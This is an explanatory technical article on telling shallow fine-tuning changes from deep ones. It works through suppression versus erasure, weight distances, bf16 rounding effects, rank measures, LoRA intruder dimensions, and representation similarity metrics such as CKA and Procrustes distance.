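# Measuring how deeply fine-tuning changes a neural network

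## What shallow and deep mean for a fine-tuning change

A neural network is a chain of arithmetic steps that depend on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A language model splits its input text into words or parts of words and turns them into lists of numbers, which pass through a stack of layers. In simplified terms, each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds a constant called a bias (which also counts as a weight), applies a fixed nonlinear function and passes the result on. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next word. The numbers a layer computes for a particular input are its activations, also called the representation at that layer. Unlike the weights, activations change with the input.

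Training sets a network's weights. A program runs the model on some text, compares the predicted probabilities with the word that follows, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The learning rate controls the size of these moves. Pretraining repeats this over a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller or narrower set of data, and the network before fine-tuning is called the base model. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) reserve "fine-tuning" for further training at a learning rate that is often ten to a thousand times lower than the pretraining average. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example outputs, while reinforcement learning (RL) trains it on scores given to its own outputs. Developers use both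 to make models follow instructions, keep to a style or refuse dangerous requests.

Suppose a base model writes English and French about equally well, and someone fine-tunes it on English alone. It soon continues every prompt in English, even French prompts. The model may have lost French or only stopped using it, and its ordinary outputs look the same in both cases. Which of these is true can also change during training. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small bilingual model fine-tuned on English stopped producing French early, and that its internal representations of French faded later.

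"French" is also more than one ability. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) notes that a model can keep the ability to translate from one language into another while losing the reverse direction, so a model that writes no French may still understand a question in French. The speed of a collapse also doesn't show whether an ability was disabled or erased. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (2025) describes a model trained further on a new language with no English in the mix, whose performance on one test dropped to nearly zero within the first few steps. A fall this sudden suggests that the ability was disabled rather than erased, but it doesn't prove either.

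### Wrappers, suppression and erasure

Jain and colleagues give a precise form to the idea that fine-tuning mostly switches existing capabilities on or off. By their definition, a model has a capability over a stated range of inputs if a linear readout (a weighted sum of activations) gives the right answer at some layer, not necessarily the last. If that capability is a function f, and the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)), where g is a small learned transformation and f is unchanged, then g is a wrapper. For example, a model that can count the a's in a string might be fine-tuned to count b's on data where there is always exactly one more b than a. It can succeed by adding one to its count of a's. If g is removed, or the model is trained out of using it, f should work again. In small models and artificial tasks, Jain and colleagues mostly found wrappers.

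A wrapper can redirect an ability, as in the counting case, or block it. Blocking is a form of suppression, which stops an ability from showing in the outputs, whereas erasure removes the information that supports the ability. In the French example, suppression might lower the score of every French word at the end of the computation and leave all the earlier steps unchanged.

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, show the difference in a network small enough to inspect by hand. It compresses 16 input features into four hidden numbers, then reconstructs the features. Each output is a weighted sum of the hidden numbers plus a bias, with negative results set to zero. They trained the network to stop reconstructing one feature, B, while keeping the compression stage fixed, and the B output fell almost to zero. They then restored only B's bias to its earlier value and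 measured how well the network's output distinguished inputs with B from inputs without it. The score rose from 0.505 to 0.815, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The weighted sum had still been responding to B, but the bias had kept the result below zero.

The same repair failed when training could also change the squeezing stage. With both stages learning at the same rate, restoring the bias gave 0.501. A linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to the hidden numbers, scored 0.511, against 0.867 when the squeezing stage stayed fixed. More flexible predictors still picked up remnants of B, so "erased" would be too strong even here. Samanta and colleagues warn that a failed probe does not prove the information is absent, so in practice a claim of erasure is always relative to the tools someone has tried.

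A larger output is not evidence that an ability has recovered, because the output must also be right. In the same network, replacing the cut-off at zero with an absolute value made the B output large again, but it grew most on inputs that lacked B, and the score fell to 0.159, far worse than guessing. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) describes a related test for image classifiers, which copies selected internal features of the original model into the altered one and counts a return of the forgotten class as a sign of suppression. A return shows that the altered model's later layers can still use those features. It is weaker evidence that the altered model would produce them unaided, because the original model supplied them.

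### Four senses of "deep"

"Shallow" and "deep" can describe four properties of a fine-tuning change. The first is its size, meaning how far the weights or activations moved. The second is its location. A change confined to the last layers leaves most of the computation as it was, whereas a change near the input alters what every later layer receives. The third is whether the change erased the old information or only suppressed it. The fourth is how hard the change is to undo, either deliberately or by accident through later training.

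The restored bias above counts as shallow in all four senses, but the four don't always go together. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, trained speech-recognition models on one language and then switched them abruptly to another, to imitate children adopted abroad who forget their first language. Measured by accuracy, the models lost the first language completely. Traces of it survived in the lowest four of 12 layers, with almost none in the other eight. Yet the models relearned the language in about 14% fewer steps than models that had never been trained on it. Calling this change simply shallow or deep would hide the differences between its effect on behaviour, its extent in each layer and how easily it was reversed.

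The number of trainable weights is a poor guide to how much fine-tuning changes a model inside. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) compared an SFT method that trained a set of weights equal in size to 0.37% of the network with RL runs that could change every weight. The SFT runs changed the pattern of activations more. The two also differed in objective, data and duration, so the comparison does not isolate a cause.

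Shallow and deep have another meaning in the safety literature, which can confuse readers. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) calls alignment shallow when it rests on the first few words of the output and deep when it holds across many. This meaning concerns position in the text and has no fixed relation to any of the four senses here.

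Researchers use six measures to study these changes, and each bears on some senses of depth and not on others.

| Measure | What it addresses | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight distance | Size; also location, if computed layer by layer | Whether the weights that moved matter to the ability |
| Representational similarity | Size and location of the change in activations | Whether the ability in question is part of what changed |
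| Probe transfer | Whether the old information is still there, and in its old form | Whether the model makes any use of it |
| Relearning speed | How hard the change is to undo on purpose | Whether quick relearning comes from stored knowledge or from general skill |
| Robustness to further tuning | How hard the change is to undo by accident | Whether the old information survives underneath |
| Behaviour off-distribution, on inputs unlike the fine-tuning data | Whether the old ability still surfaces somewhere, which would rule out erasure | What a silence on the tested inputs means |

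### The models a measurement needs

After the language switch from German to French, the speech model of Plantinga and colleagues still predicted the next piece of a German sentence correctly 25.9% of the time. But it scored 25.4% on the same test when they fed the predictor shuffled input instead of a real representation of the audio, so almost all of its score came from guessing based on the preceding text. A raw value of any of the six measures means little without the same value for other models to compare it with.

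Measuring a fine-tuning change starts with the base model, because a property of the fine-tuned model may have been there before fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues studied Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model from Alibaba, and drew a graph linking internal features at two layers that tend to be active together. In the base model, the top 1% of active receiving features already held 42.7% of the link weight. The RL-trained version had the same concentration of links in a handful of features, which could easily be mistaken for an effect of reinforcement learning by someone who looked only at that version.

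Repeating the fine-tuning with the same recipe but a different random seed shows how much of a difference is ordinary variation. The seed is the number that determines things like the order of the data and the starting values of any added weights. For their SFT recipe, Chen and colleagues found that the graphs of two reruns were 0.034 to 0.038 apart, on a scale from 0 (the same strongest links) to 1 (none in common), while the distance from the base model was 0.057 to 0.061. The fine-tuning had an effect beyond the noise, but changing only the seed produced a gap more than half as large. The result was less clear for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. After 29 steps, its runs were 0.032 to 0.036 from the base model and 0.030 to 0.033 from one another. Someone with only one run, 0.033 from the base model, would have reported a change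 without knowing that reruns can differ by as much. However, a distance within the spread of reruns does not prove that the fine-tuning had no effect, because every run may share the same small change.

If fine-tuning altered the model no more than a rerun does, the base would behave like one more run, and with k reruns any of the k + 1 models could have been the odd one out. So even if all k runs lie further from the base than any two of them lie from each other, the probability of seeing this by chance can be as high as 1/(k + 1), however wide the gap. That limit is 1/5 with four reruns, and getting it down to the customary 5% takes 19. Chen and colleagues eventually ran 20 for their SFT recipe, all of which passed. Few studies can run that many, and with three or four reruns the spread is better used to judge the size of the change than to test its significance.

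A model that never had the ability provides a baseline for its absence. In the running example, this is a model pretrained without French. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) did the equivalent for image classifiers, training ten from scratch without one class of image. They then compared internal representations using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores how similarly two models arrange the same inputs, from 0 to 1. One unlearning method cut accuracy on the forgotten class to zero, but the resulting model scored 0.603 against the ten, only slightly above the untouched original's 0.580. Unlearning had therefore barely moved the model's representations towards those of models that never saw the class. Another model trained without the class scored 0.800. The realistic ceiling is therefore 0.8 rather than 1, because models trained without the class differ among themselves.

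This comparison model may differ from the base model in more than its lack of French. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) proves, in a simplified setting, that removing even an arbitrarily small amount of data can lead retraining to features that the full-data model never had. A gap between the fine-tuned model and the never-French one may therefore consist partly of leftover French and partly of whatever the second model learned instead. Related abilities also make the gap harder to interpret. Plantinga and colleagues looked for traces of German in models that had moved from German to French and found a residual similarity to German models of 8.3%, on a scale where zero is the similarity between models of two different languages. Models that had moved from *English* to French, with no training on German, showed 6.3%, with overlapping margins of error, so much of the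 apparent German was probably what English and German have in common. Only relearning distinguished the two groups, with the German-to-French models needing 12.8% fewer steps than the English-to-French ones. A good never-French model should therefore be trained on some other language in place of French.

If resources allow, it helps to add a fourth model, trained from random weights towards the same end as the fine-tuned model. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example. Lee and colleagues pretrained one model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on both English and Korean text, until the two agreed almost perfectly. They also trained a randomly initialised network to copy the same outputs. All three models now behaved as if they had not learned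 Korean. But when each was trained on Korean text, the formerly bilingual model learned the language much faster than the other two, which learned at about the same pace. The two copies had the same target, so the difference between them came from their starting weights.

These models had 100 million parameters. A second pretraining run is usually infeasible for a model thousands of times larger, so researchers have to use small stand-ins or controls that need less compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists several such controls, including networks with randomised weights, partly trained checkpoints and shuffled labels. If a method finds the same pattern in these controls, the pattern is not evidence about the fine-tuning. The controls can show that a method is unreliable, but they cannot show what a competent model without French looks like.

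### Writing the claim down first

With six measures, dozens of layers and up to four kinds of comparison model, a researcher can find a combination that supports almost any account of what fine-tuning did. The claim that "the change was only superficial" is too vague to be proved wrong, and it invites generalisation from one model to all models. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) treat the popular view that safety training alters outputs more than representations as a hypothesis about particular models and interventions, and consider it unsettled in general.

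One testable version of the French claim is a prediction about a model fine-tuned for 1,000 steps on English only. A new probe trained on its middle layers will identify the topic of French sentences as accurately as a probe trained on the base model, to within the spread of five reruns, and clearly more accurately than one trained on a model pretrained without French. This version specifies the ability, the inputs, the sense of depth, the comparison models and the result that would refute it. How fast French would return needs a separate prediction.

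Chen and colleagues twice revised how they described their results after further checks. In their first DPO results, the number of runs outside the spread of reruns rose from none of four at 12 training steps to two at 29 and all four at 60, which looked like an effect that grew with training. But they had built some of the graphs on a different type of graphics processor, which alone shifted the scores by about as much as a change of seed. When they rebuilt the graphs on one type, the counts were three, one and three, and they withdrew the interpretation. They also preregistered a test of whether SFT had changed the model's mechanism as well as its pattern of activity. Disturbing the features that stood out after SFT moved the output 12 times as much, on average, as disturbing random ones, but the registered question was whether SFT had made the features it displaced matter more than they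 did in the base model. At two of the three settings the effect went in the opposite direction, and the third failed its quality check, so they stopped using the word "rewiring".

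## Measuring how far the weights moved

Weight distance is the cheapest of the six measures, because it needs only the two sets of weights and no test inputs. Take a weight matrix W from the base model and the matching matrix W′ from the fine-tuned one, and write ΔW for the difference W′ − W. The Euclidean distance squares every entry of ΔW, adds the squares and takes the root:

‖ΔW‖ = √(Δw₁² + Δw₂² + … + Δwₙ²)

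A large matrix can give a large distance even if each weight barely moved, so the relative distance, ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖, is more useful, where ‖W‖ is the same formula applied to the base weights. A value of 0.05 means the change is 5% as large as the original matrix. Calculating this ratio for each matrix, rather than once for the whole network, shows which parts of the network changed most.

The share of weights changed is the number of nonzero entries in ΔW divided by n. Many papers instead report the share left unchanged, under the name "sparsity". The effective rank estimates the number of independent directions in ΔW.

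Before calculating any of these measures, researchers should check that the second model was fine-tuned from the first. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, does this with the cosine between the two sets of weights, which is 1 if they point the same way and near 0 if they are unrelated. Base models and their instruction-tuned versions scored at least 0.99. But the released SFT version of OLMo 2 1B, an open model, scored 0.00 against the main release of its supposed base and 0.995 against a checkpoint from late in pretraining, which was evidently its real base.

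Altaf found relative distances of 1% to 13% between the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models with up to 8 billion weights. In OLMo 2 1B, SFT changed the weights by 9.8%, and the later DPO and RL stages changed them by less than 0.5% each. Specialist code and maths models, which had much more training after the base model, had relative distances of about 100%. The models differ in data, learning rate and length of training, so these figures show the rough scale of the changes but can't be used to rank the methods.

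### What distance to expect

Most language-model training uses Adam, a rule for turning gradients into weight changes. A gradient gives the direction and steepness of improvement for each weight. Adam divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, so one step moves the weight by roughly the learning rate, whether the gradient is large or small.

Suppose fine-tuning takes 1,000 steps, each moving a weight by the learning rate of 0.00001. If every step goes in the same direction, the weight ends up 1,000 × 0.00001 = 0.01 from where it started. If the directions are random, the steps mostly cancel, and the typical distance grows with the square root of their number, reaching √1,000 × 0.00001, or about 0.0003. For weights with a typical size of 0.02, the relative distance is 50% in the first case and 1.6% in the second. A learning rate that falls steadily to zero would halve the first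 distance and divide the second by √3. These distances can be calculated from the training settings alone and help in judging whether a measured distance is surprising.

*Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) compared real training with this random walk. The model, OpenCoder-1.5B, was trained at a constant learning rate of 0.0003, and Wilam measured three weight matrices in one of its 24 layers. Over 1,000 steps, the matrices moved 0.51 to 0.67 times as far as random signs predict. Over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, the ratio was 0.65 early in training and 0.30 late, so steps cancelled each other more as training went on. The weights were still moving long after the behaviour Wilam tested had settled. The random-walk baseline also applies to fine-tuning, but the ratios may differ, because Wilam measured pretraining at a learning rate 30 times that of the example.

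How much successive fine-tuning steps agree depends on the training signal. *Not How Many, But Which* (Sehanobish and Lovering, 2026) compares SFT with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an RL method that scores several answers to the same question against one another. On maths problems, 81% to 93% of the SFT gradient survived when successive steps were added up, but only 18% to 28% of the GRPO gradient did. SFT should therefore lie closer to the same-sign case and GRPO closer to the random one. These measurements come from the start of training and cover only a small set of added weights, so the proportions could differ later in a run or in the full model. Still, a smaller distance after RL may partly reflect steps that cancelled, even if training was just as long and used the same learning rate.

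### How many weights changed

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public checkpoints from before and after each training stage. RL left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, whereas SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. Much of this contrast may come from rounding, so it doesn't establish that RL adjusts a small part of the network while SFT changes most of it.

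Developers usually store weights in bf16, a 16-bit number format with between two and three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 values are 0.00012 apart, so a weight that starts at one of them must move 0.00006 before its stored value changes. At a learning rate of 0.000001, which is common in RL, 1,000 random-sign steps move a weight by about 0.00003. If these movements follow a bell curve, about 95% of weights of this size will appear unchanged. If the learning rate is 0.00001 and everything else is the same, only about 15% will appear unchanged. Real steps are not purely random and weights vary in size, but the calculation shows how a difference in learning rate alone could look like a difference between RL and SFT.

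Training software often keeps a finer 32-bit master copy of the weights, where small steps can accumulate. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes a GRPO run in which each update changed more than 99.4% of the master weights but under 1% of the bf16 copy. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports a similar gap and explains that a bf16 weight changes only once enough small updates have carried its master weight across a rounding boundary. In the example above, at a learning rate of 0.000001, that takes about 60 steps in the same direction. This fits *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026), where the bf16 copy that generated answers lagged the master weights by 50 to 150 steps. The percentages of weights changed compare consecutive steps, so they are more extreme than a comparison of the base model with the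 final one.

The measured share of unchanged weights also depends on the test for "unchanged". Mukherjee and colleagues counted two bf16 values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Near 0.001, neighbouring bf16 values are only 0.0000076 apart, so a weight that moved to the next value would still count as unchanged. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a tolerance proportional to the weight, which is equivalent to checking whether the stored bits are identical. They found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after RL and 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. RL still left more weights unchanged than SFT, but the RL figures were lower than with the fixed tolerance. When they raised the learning rate in an RL run, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared.

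Zhu and colleagues think rounding is only part of the explanation. Five RL runs from the same base, on different data, tended to change the same weights. In one layer, about 58% of the weights changed by either of two runs were changed by both, compared with roughly 43% expected by chance. They take this as evidence that the pretrained network influences which weights RL changes. But rounding could also produce some of the overlap, because bf16 can record smaller changes in smaller weights, and all five runs started with the same small weights. Zhu and colleagues did find that visible RL changes fell on small weights more often than expected by chance.

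The contrast also depends on the training data. Mukherjee and colleagues found that SFT on a model's own successful answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on data unlike the model's own outputs left only about 7% unchanged. The data's similarity to what the model already produces may therefore matter more than whether the method is RL. They also repeated two preference-training and RL runs, freezing from the start the weights that had not changed the first time. The new models scored as well as the originals or better, and at least 90% of their weights matched the originals. In these cases, the visible changes were enough to produce the new behaviour, even if training had also computed updates that left no visible change.

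For a new measurement, it is best to compare the 32-bit master weights, if they are available, and to report the share of identical bf16 values separately. If training kept no master copy, rounding may have permanently discarded most of the updates. This happened in Altaf's first runs, where 77% to 98% of the weights never changed. A released bf16 model also lacks any change that rounding removed. A high share of unchanged weights then describes the released file accurately, but it is a poor guide to which weights training would have changed without rounding.

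### How many directions the change uses

Mukherjee and colleagues found that their sparse RL updates were nearly full rank, at 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum. The few weights that changed were spread across almost every independent direction a matrix has. Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into such directions and gives each a strength, its singular value σ. Ordinary rank counts every direction with nonzero strength, so faint noise is enough to bring it close to the maximum.

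Effective rank is a softer count. It converts the strengths into shares, qᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …), and combines them as

effective rank = exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ)

The effective rank equals the number of directions if all are equally strong. An alternative is the stable rank, Σσᵢ² / σ₁², where σ₁ is the largest singular value. A matrix with one direction of strength 10 and 99 of strength 1 has an effective rank of about 88 but a stable rank of about 2, because the effective rank depends mostly on the many weak directions and the stable rank on the strong one.

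The same gap between effective rank and stable rank appears in real updates. After SFT of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, Altaf measured an average effective rank of 82% of the maximum, against 93% for random noise. The stable rank was 10%, against 44% for noise. The update had a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones, so the effective rank alone could make it look almost random. Altaf therefore recommends calculating the same measure on a random matrix of the same shape for comparison.

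Beating the noise baseline is still weak evidence of what the model learned. In Altaf's experiments on the same model, training on instructions, Wikipedia and code produced nearly the same stable rank. Training on text with scrambled word order produced the most concentrated update of all, and Altaf could not explain why. DPO produced a stable rank of 5.3% of the maximum with real preference labels and 5.5% when half the labels were swapped at random, which left no preference to learn.

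Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits the rank of ΔW in advance. It freezes W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that ΔW = (α/r)BA, where r is the maximum rank and α is a scaling constant. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and r = 8, it trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The distance should be calculated from the product BA. Doubling B and halving A leaves BA unchanged, so the distances that B and A moved separately have no clear meaning.

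A low-rank change can still disturb the model. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) searched the strongest directions of each fine-tuned matrix for any that resembled none of the base matrix's directions, which they call intruder dimensions. LoRA models had many of them, while fully fine-tuned models had almost none in their top ten directions. Weakening the intruder dimensions after training made the models much better at predicting text like their pretraining data, with little loss on the new task, so these dimensions caused some of the forgetting. LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning overall, but with some settings it forgot more. Effective rank did not explain the differences in behaviour.

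Zhu and colleagues used the same approach to compare SFT with RL. They measured how far the strongest directions of whole weight matrices rotated during training, and found much larger rotations after SFT. Their comparisons included SFT and RL versions of Qwen3-14B with matched maths scores, so how well the models learned the task probably doesn't explain the difference. This result supports the claim that RL preserves more of the base model's weight structure, and it is better evidence than the count of unchanged weights because rounding has little effect on the strongest directions.

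### Why distance and behaviour come apart

Two networks can have very different weights and compute exactly the same function. For example, suppose a hidden unit replaces negative values with zero and passes on positive ones. Multiplying its incoming weights and bias by 10 makes its output ten times larger, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 cancels the effect on the next layer. If the unit has no bias and one weight of 0.5 on each side, the weights become 5 and 0.05. This moves them a Euclidean distance of about 4.5 without changing any of the network's outputs.

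Weight distance counts all movement in the weights, including movement that has no effect on the network's output. For example, swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, leaves the function unchanged. So does adding a rotation to one matrix and reversing it in the next, provided there is no nonlinear function between them. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so it is unlikely to produce a completely rearranged copy, but it can still move the weights some way in directions that don't affect the output.

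Zhu and colleagues used these symmetries to rotate or rearrange parts of two layers in Qwen3-4B-Base without changing what the model computed, then trained it with RL. In those two layers, the overlap between the weights that changed and those that changed in an ordinary run fell to chance, while it stayed high in the other layers. They conclude that the structure of the pretrained weights determines where RL makes its changes. The result is less surprising given that the same position in a matrix no longer has the same role after the rearrangement. Either way, a map of changed weights depends partly on which of many equivalent sets of weights the model started with.

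The opposite problem is that a small movement can have a large effect. One way to measure the effect is KL divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution, here over next words, departs from another. For a small weight change Δ, written as a list of numbers,

KL ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how strongly the output probabilities respond to movement in each direction. A movement of 0.01 in a direction with sensitivity 1,000 gives a KL divergence of 0.05. The same movement in a direction with sensitivity 0.1 gives 0.000005, or 10,000 times less.

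Zhu and colleagues use this relation to argue that RL makes small weight changes because it keeps each step's outputs close to those of the previous step. If the KL divergence is at most K, the weights can move at most about √(2K/μ), where μ is the lowest sensitivity among the directions in which they move. If they move in a direction that leaves the function unchanged, μ is zero and the formula sets no limit. A small change in behaviour therefore implies a small weight change only if the weights don't move in such directions.

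Altaf showed directly that weight changes of the same size can have very different effects. The developers' post-training of Qwen3-0.6B raised its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, from 59.5% to 64.5%. When Altaf instead changed each of the base model's matrices randomly by the same amount as post-training had, accuracy fell to between 4% and 6%. These random changes altered the effective rank of the full weight matrices by only about 0.5%. This undermines an earlier argument that post-training must be superficial because it leaves that rank nearly constant, since changes that ruin the model's accuracy can do the same.

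Which weights move also matters. Sehanobish and Lovering used GRPO to train only 10,000 of the parameters in a LoRA adapter. Training those with the most consistent gradients raised Qwen2.5-1.5B from 9.5% to 64.2% on GSM8K, while training 10,000 chosen at random raised it to only 9.8%. Yet under GRPO, the selected parameters moved just 1.4 to 2.1 times as far as random ones. Distance is also a poor guide to where an ability is located in the network. In Wilam's study, the weights of the neurons that responded most to a piece of Python grammar moved almost exactly as far as those of random neurons in the same layer.

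### Counting information instead of distance

Another approach is to ask how much information it takes to adapt a model. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define this as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on a task when it has access to the model's weights:

C(T at δ | θ) = the smallest length of P for which score(P, θ) ≥ δ

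Here T is the task, δ is the target score, θ is the set of weights and P is the program. The program may contain a prompt, training examples with the code to train on them, or the weights of an adapter. Its length includes whatever it contains, in compressed form, but not standard software libraries. No procedure can find the true minimum in general, so the length of any program that works is only an upper bound.

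Some of the bounds are very low. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo3 model to 72.2% on GSM8K. No base model that Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested scored above 29.6% before adaptation. On English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised the 7-billion-parameter version's BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 22.63 to 34.43. These results support the idea that the base models already contained most of what the tasks required.

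But the answer depends heavily on the target score. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, kept improving on GSM8K until the program reached about 50 billion bits, roughly the size of the whole model in bf16. After the developers' post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought little gain. That post-training had included GSM8K's training data, which may explain part of the difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues report the whole curve of length against score rather than setting a threshold below which adaptation counts as superficial.

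Counting bits avoids the problem of weight symmetries, because the count does not depend on how far any weight moves. By this measure, an update to billions of weights can contain far less than one bit of information per weight. Earlier work compressed weight changes to about one bit per weight, which would be 3 billion bits for SmolLM3. But the largest dataset in the study takes up only 30 million bits, and a program containing that data and the training code can recreate the whole update.

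A short program can run training that changes every weight, so a low bit count does not imply a small change inside the network. The measure also describes what a task requires, not what a particular fine-tuning run did. Making the bilingual model answer in English might take only a one-line prompt, even if the fine-tuning had erased its French. To find out whether the French survived, one would need to compare the length of the program needed to restore it in the fine-tuned model with the length needed to add French to a model that never had it.

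## Comparing internal representations before and after

Networks with different weights can compute the same function, so the second of the six measures compares activations rather than weights. Researchers run the base model and the fine-tuned model on the same inputs and measure how much each layer's activations have changed. The result depends on the inputs, so researchers can measure the change separately for French and English text.

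### Recording the activations

Both models must read the same text. If each writes its own continuation, the activations will differ because the texts differ, even if the networks still work in the same way. The kind of text matters too. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early 12-layer language model from Google, on several tasks (*What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, 2020). Its activations changed much more on text from the fine-tuning task than on sentences from Wikipedia, so a comparison on general text alone would have made the change look smaller.

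A language model computes a separate list of activations for every token (a word or part of a word), so the next choice is which tokens to compare. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) averaged the activations over all the tokens of each input. This is simple, but changes in opposite directions at different tokens cancel out. Merchant and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing 5,000 individual tokens. The last choice is which layers to compare. Billa used seven, from a tenth of the way through the network to the final layer.

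For each layer, this gives two tables, X from the base model and Y from the fine-tuned one. Each has n rows, one per input or token, and p columns, one per activation. Both metrics below start by centring the tables, that is, subtracting each column's mean from its entries.

### CKA and Procrustes distance

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA for comparing neural networks. Its usual, linear form is

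CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is again the root of the sum of squared entries. The formula is easier to understand through the product XXᵀ, a table with one row and one column per input. Each entry measures how similar two inputs' activations are in the base model. CKA is the cosine between this table and the matching one for the fine-tuned model, so it equals 1 if both models arrange the inputs in the same way.

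Procrustes distance also divides each centred table by its own size, so that ‖X‖ = ‖Y‖ = 1. It then finds the rotation R, possibly with a reflection, that brings Y closest to X:

d(X, Y) = min ‖X − YR‖ = √(2 − 2s)

Here s is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. The distance is 0 if some rotation makes the tables identical, and it can't exceed √2. Some papers report its square, which ranges from 0 to 2.

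Neither metric changes if fine-tuning rotates all the activations, reorders the neurons, multiplies every activation by the same number or adds the same vector to every input's activations. Both respond to uneven stretching, where some directions grow more than others. *POUR* (2025) proves that mild uneven stretching moves CKA only slightly, and counts this as a strength. Kornblith and colleagues chose not to ignore such stretching altogether because a metric that ignored every invertible linear change could not distinguish between any two full-rank representations with at least as many columns as rows, making it useless for wide layers.

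Ignoring rotation makes sense for two networks trained from different random weights, because neuron 5 in one need not correspond to neuron 5 in the other. A fine-tuned model, however, starts with the base model's directions, and its later layers rely on information being in those directions. If fine-tuning rotated the activations at layer 10 but left the later layers unchanged, the model would probably produce nonsense, yet CKA at layer 10 would still be 1. It therefore helps to calculate ‖X − Y‖ / ‖X‖ without any rotation as well. If this is large and the Procrustes distance is small, the model has kept the arrangement of the inputs relative to one another but represents them along new directions.

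Centring can also hide a change. In the small network of Samanta and colleagues, the altered bias that suppressed a feature adds the same amount for every input, so centring removes its whole effect from activations recorded before the cut-off at zero. Reporting how far the column means moved reveals the change.

Too few inputs make CKA too high. For two tables of independent random numbers, each with n rows and p columns, CKA is about p / (p + n), so 290 rows and 768 columns give 0.73. The bias is usually smaller for real activations, which vary mostly along a few directions. Shuffling the rows of Y and recalculating CKA shows what score unrelated inputs would get. Kornblith and colleagues also mention an unbiased estimator for the quantity CKA is based on.

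### What a score near 1 can miss

Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated features, one with variance 100 and one with variance 1, and fine-tuning deletes the second entirely. For uncorrelated features with variances v, deleting some of them gives

CKA = √(Σv² over the features kept / Σv² over all features)

which here is √(10,000 / 10,001), or 0.99995. A probe that relied on the second feature would now be guessing, but CKA would round to 1. The formula squares the variances, so a feature with a hundredth of the variance counts for a ten-thousandth as much. Procrustes distance doesn't square them:

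d = √(2 − 2√(Σv over the features kept / Σv over all features))

This gives a Procrustes distance of 0.10, about 7% of the maximum. The two measures differ more if the layer has forty features of variance 1 alongside the large one and fine-tuning deletes all forty. Although those features carried 29% of the total variance, CKA is still 0.998. The Procrustes distance rises to 0.56.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, found the same weakness in a real model. They proposed that a good metric should be sensitive, responding to changes that affect what a network can do, and specific, responding little to changes that don't. To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components (the directions in which the activations vary) from BERT's last layer, starting with those of lowest variance. They counted a change as detectable once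 the measured distance between the original and altered layers exceeded the distance between two networks trained with different seeds.

The difference measured by CKA reached the level of ordinary variation between seeds only after 97% of the components had been deleted. By then, the accuracy of a linear probe for positive or negative sentiment had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Procrustes distance was more sensitive and reached that level at about 85%, when the probe's accuracy was 70%. Even so, a substantial loss can stay within the range of variation between seeds.

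CKA did better on specificity. Ding and colleagues compared BERT models that differed only in their random seeds, expecting layer 7 of one model to be closer to layer 7 of another than to distant layers of its own network. CKA could distinguish layers about three apart, while Procrustes distance could do so only at a gap of four or five. A metric based on canonical correlation analysis, an older statistical method, failed the test because it placed layer 7 of one model further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer in its own network.

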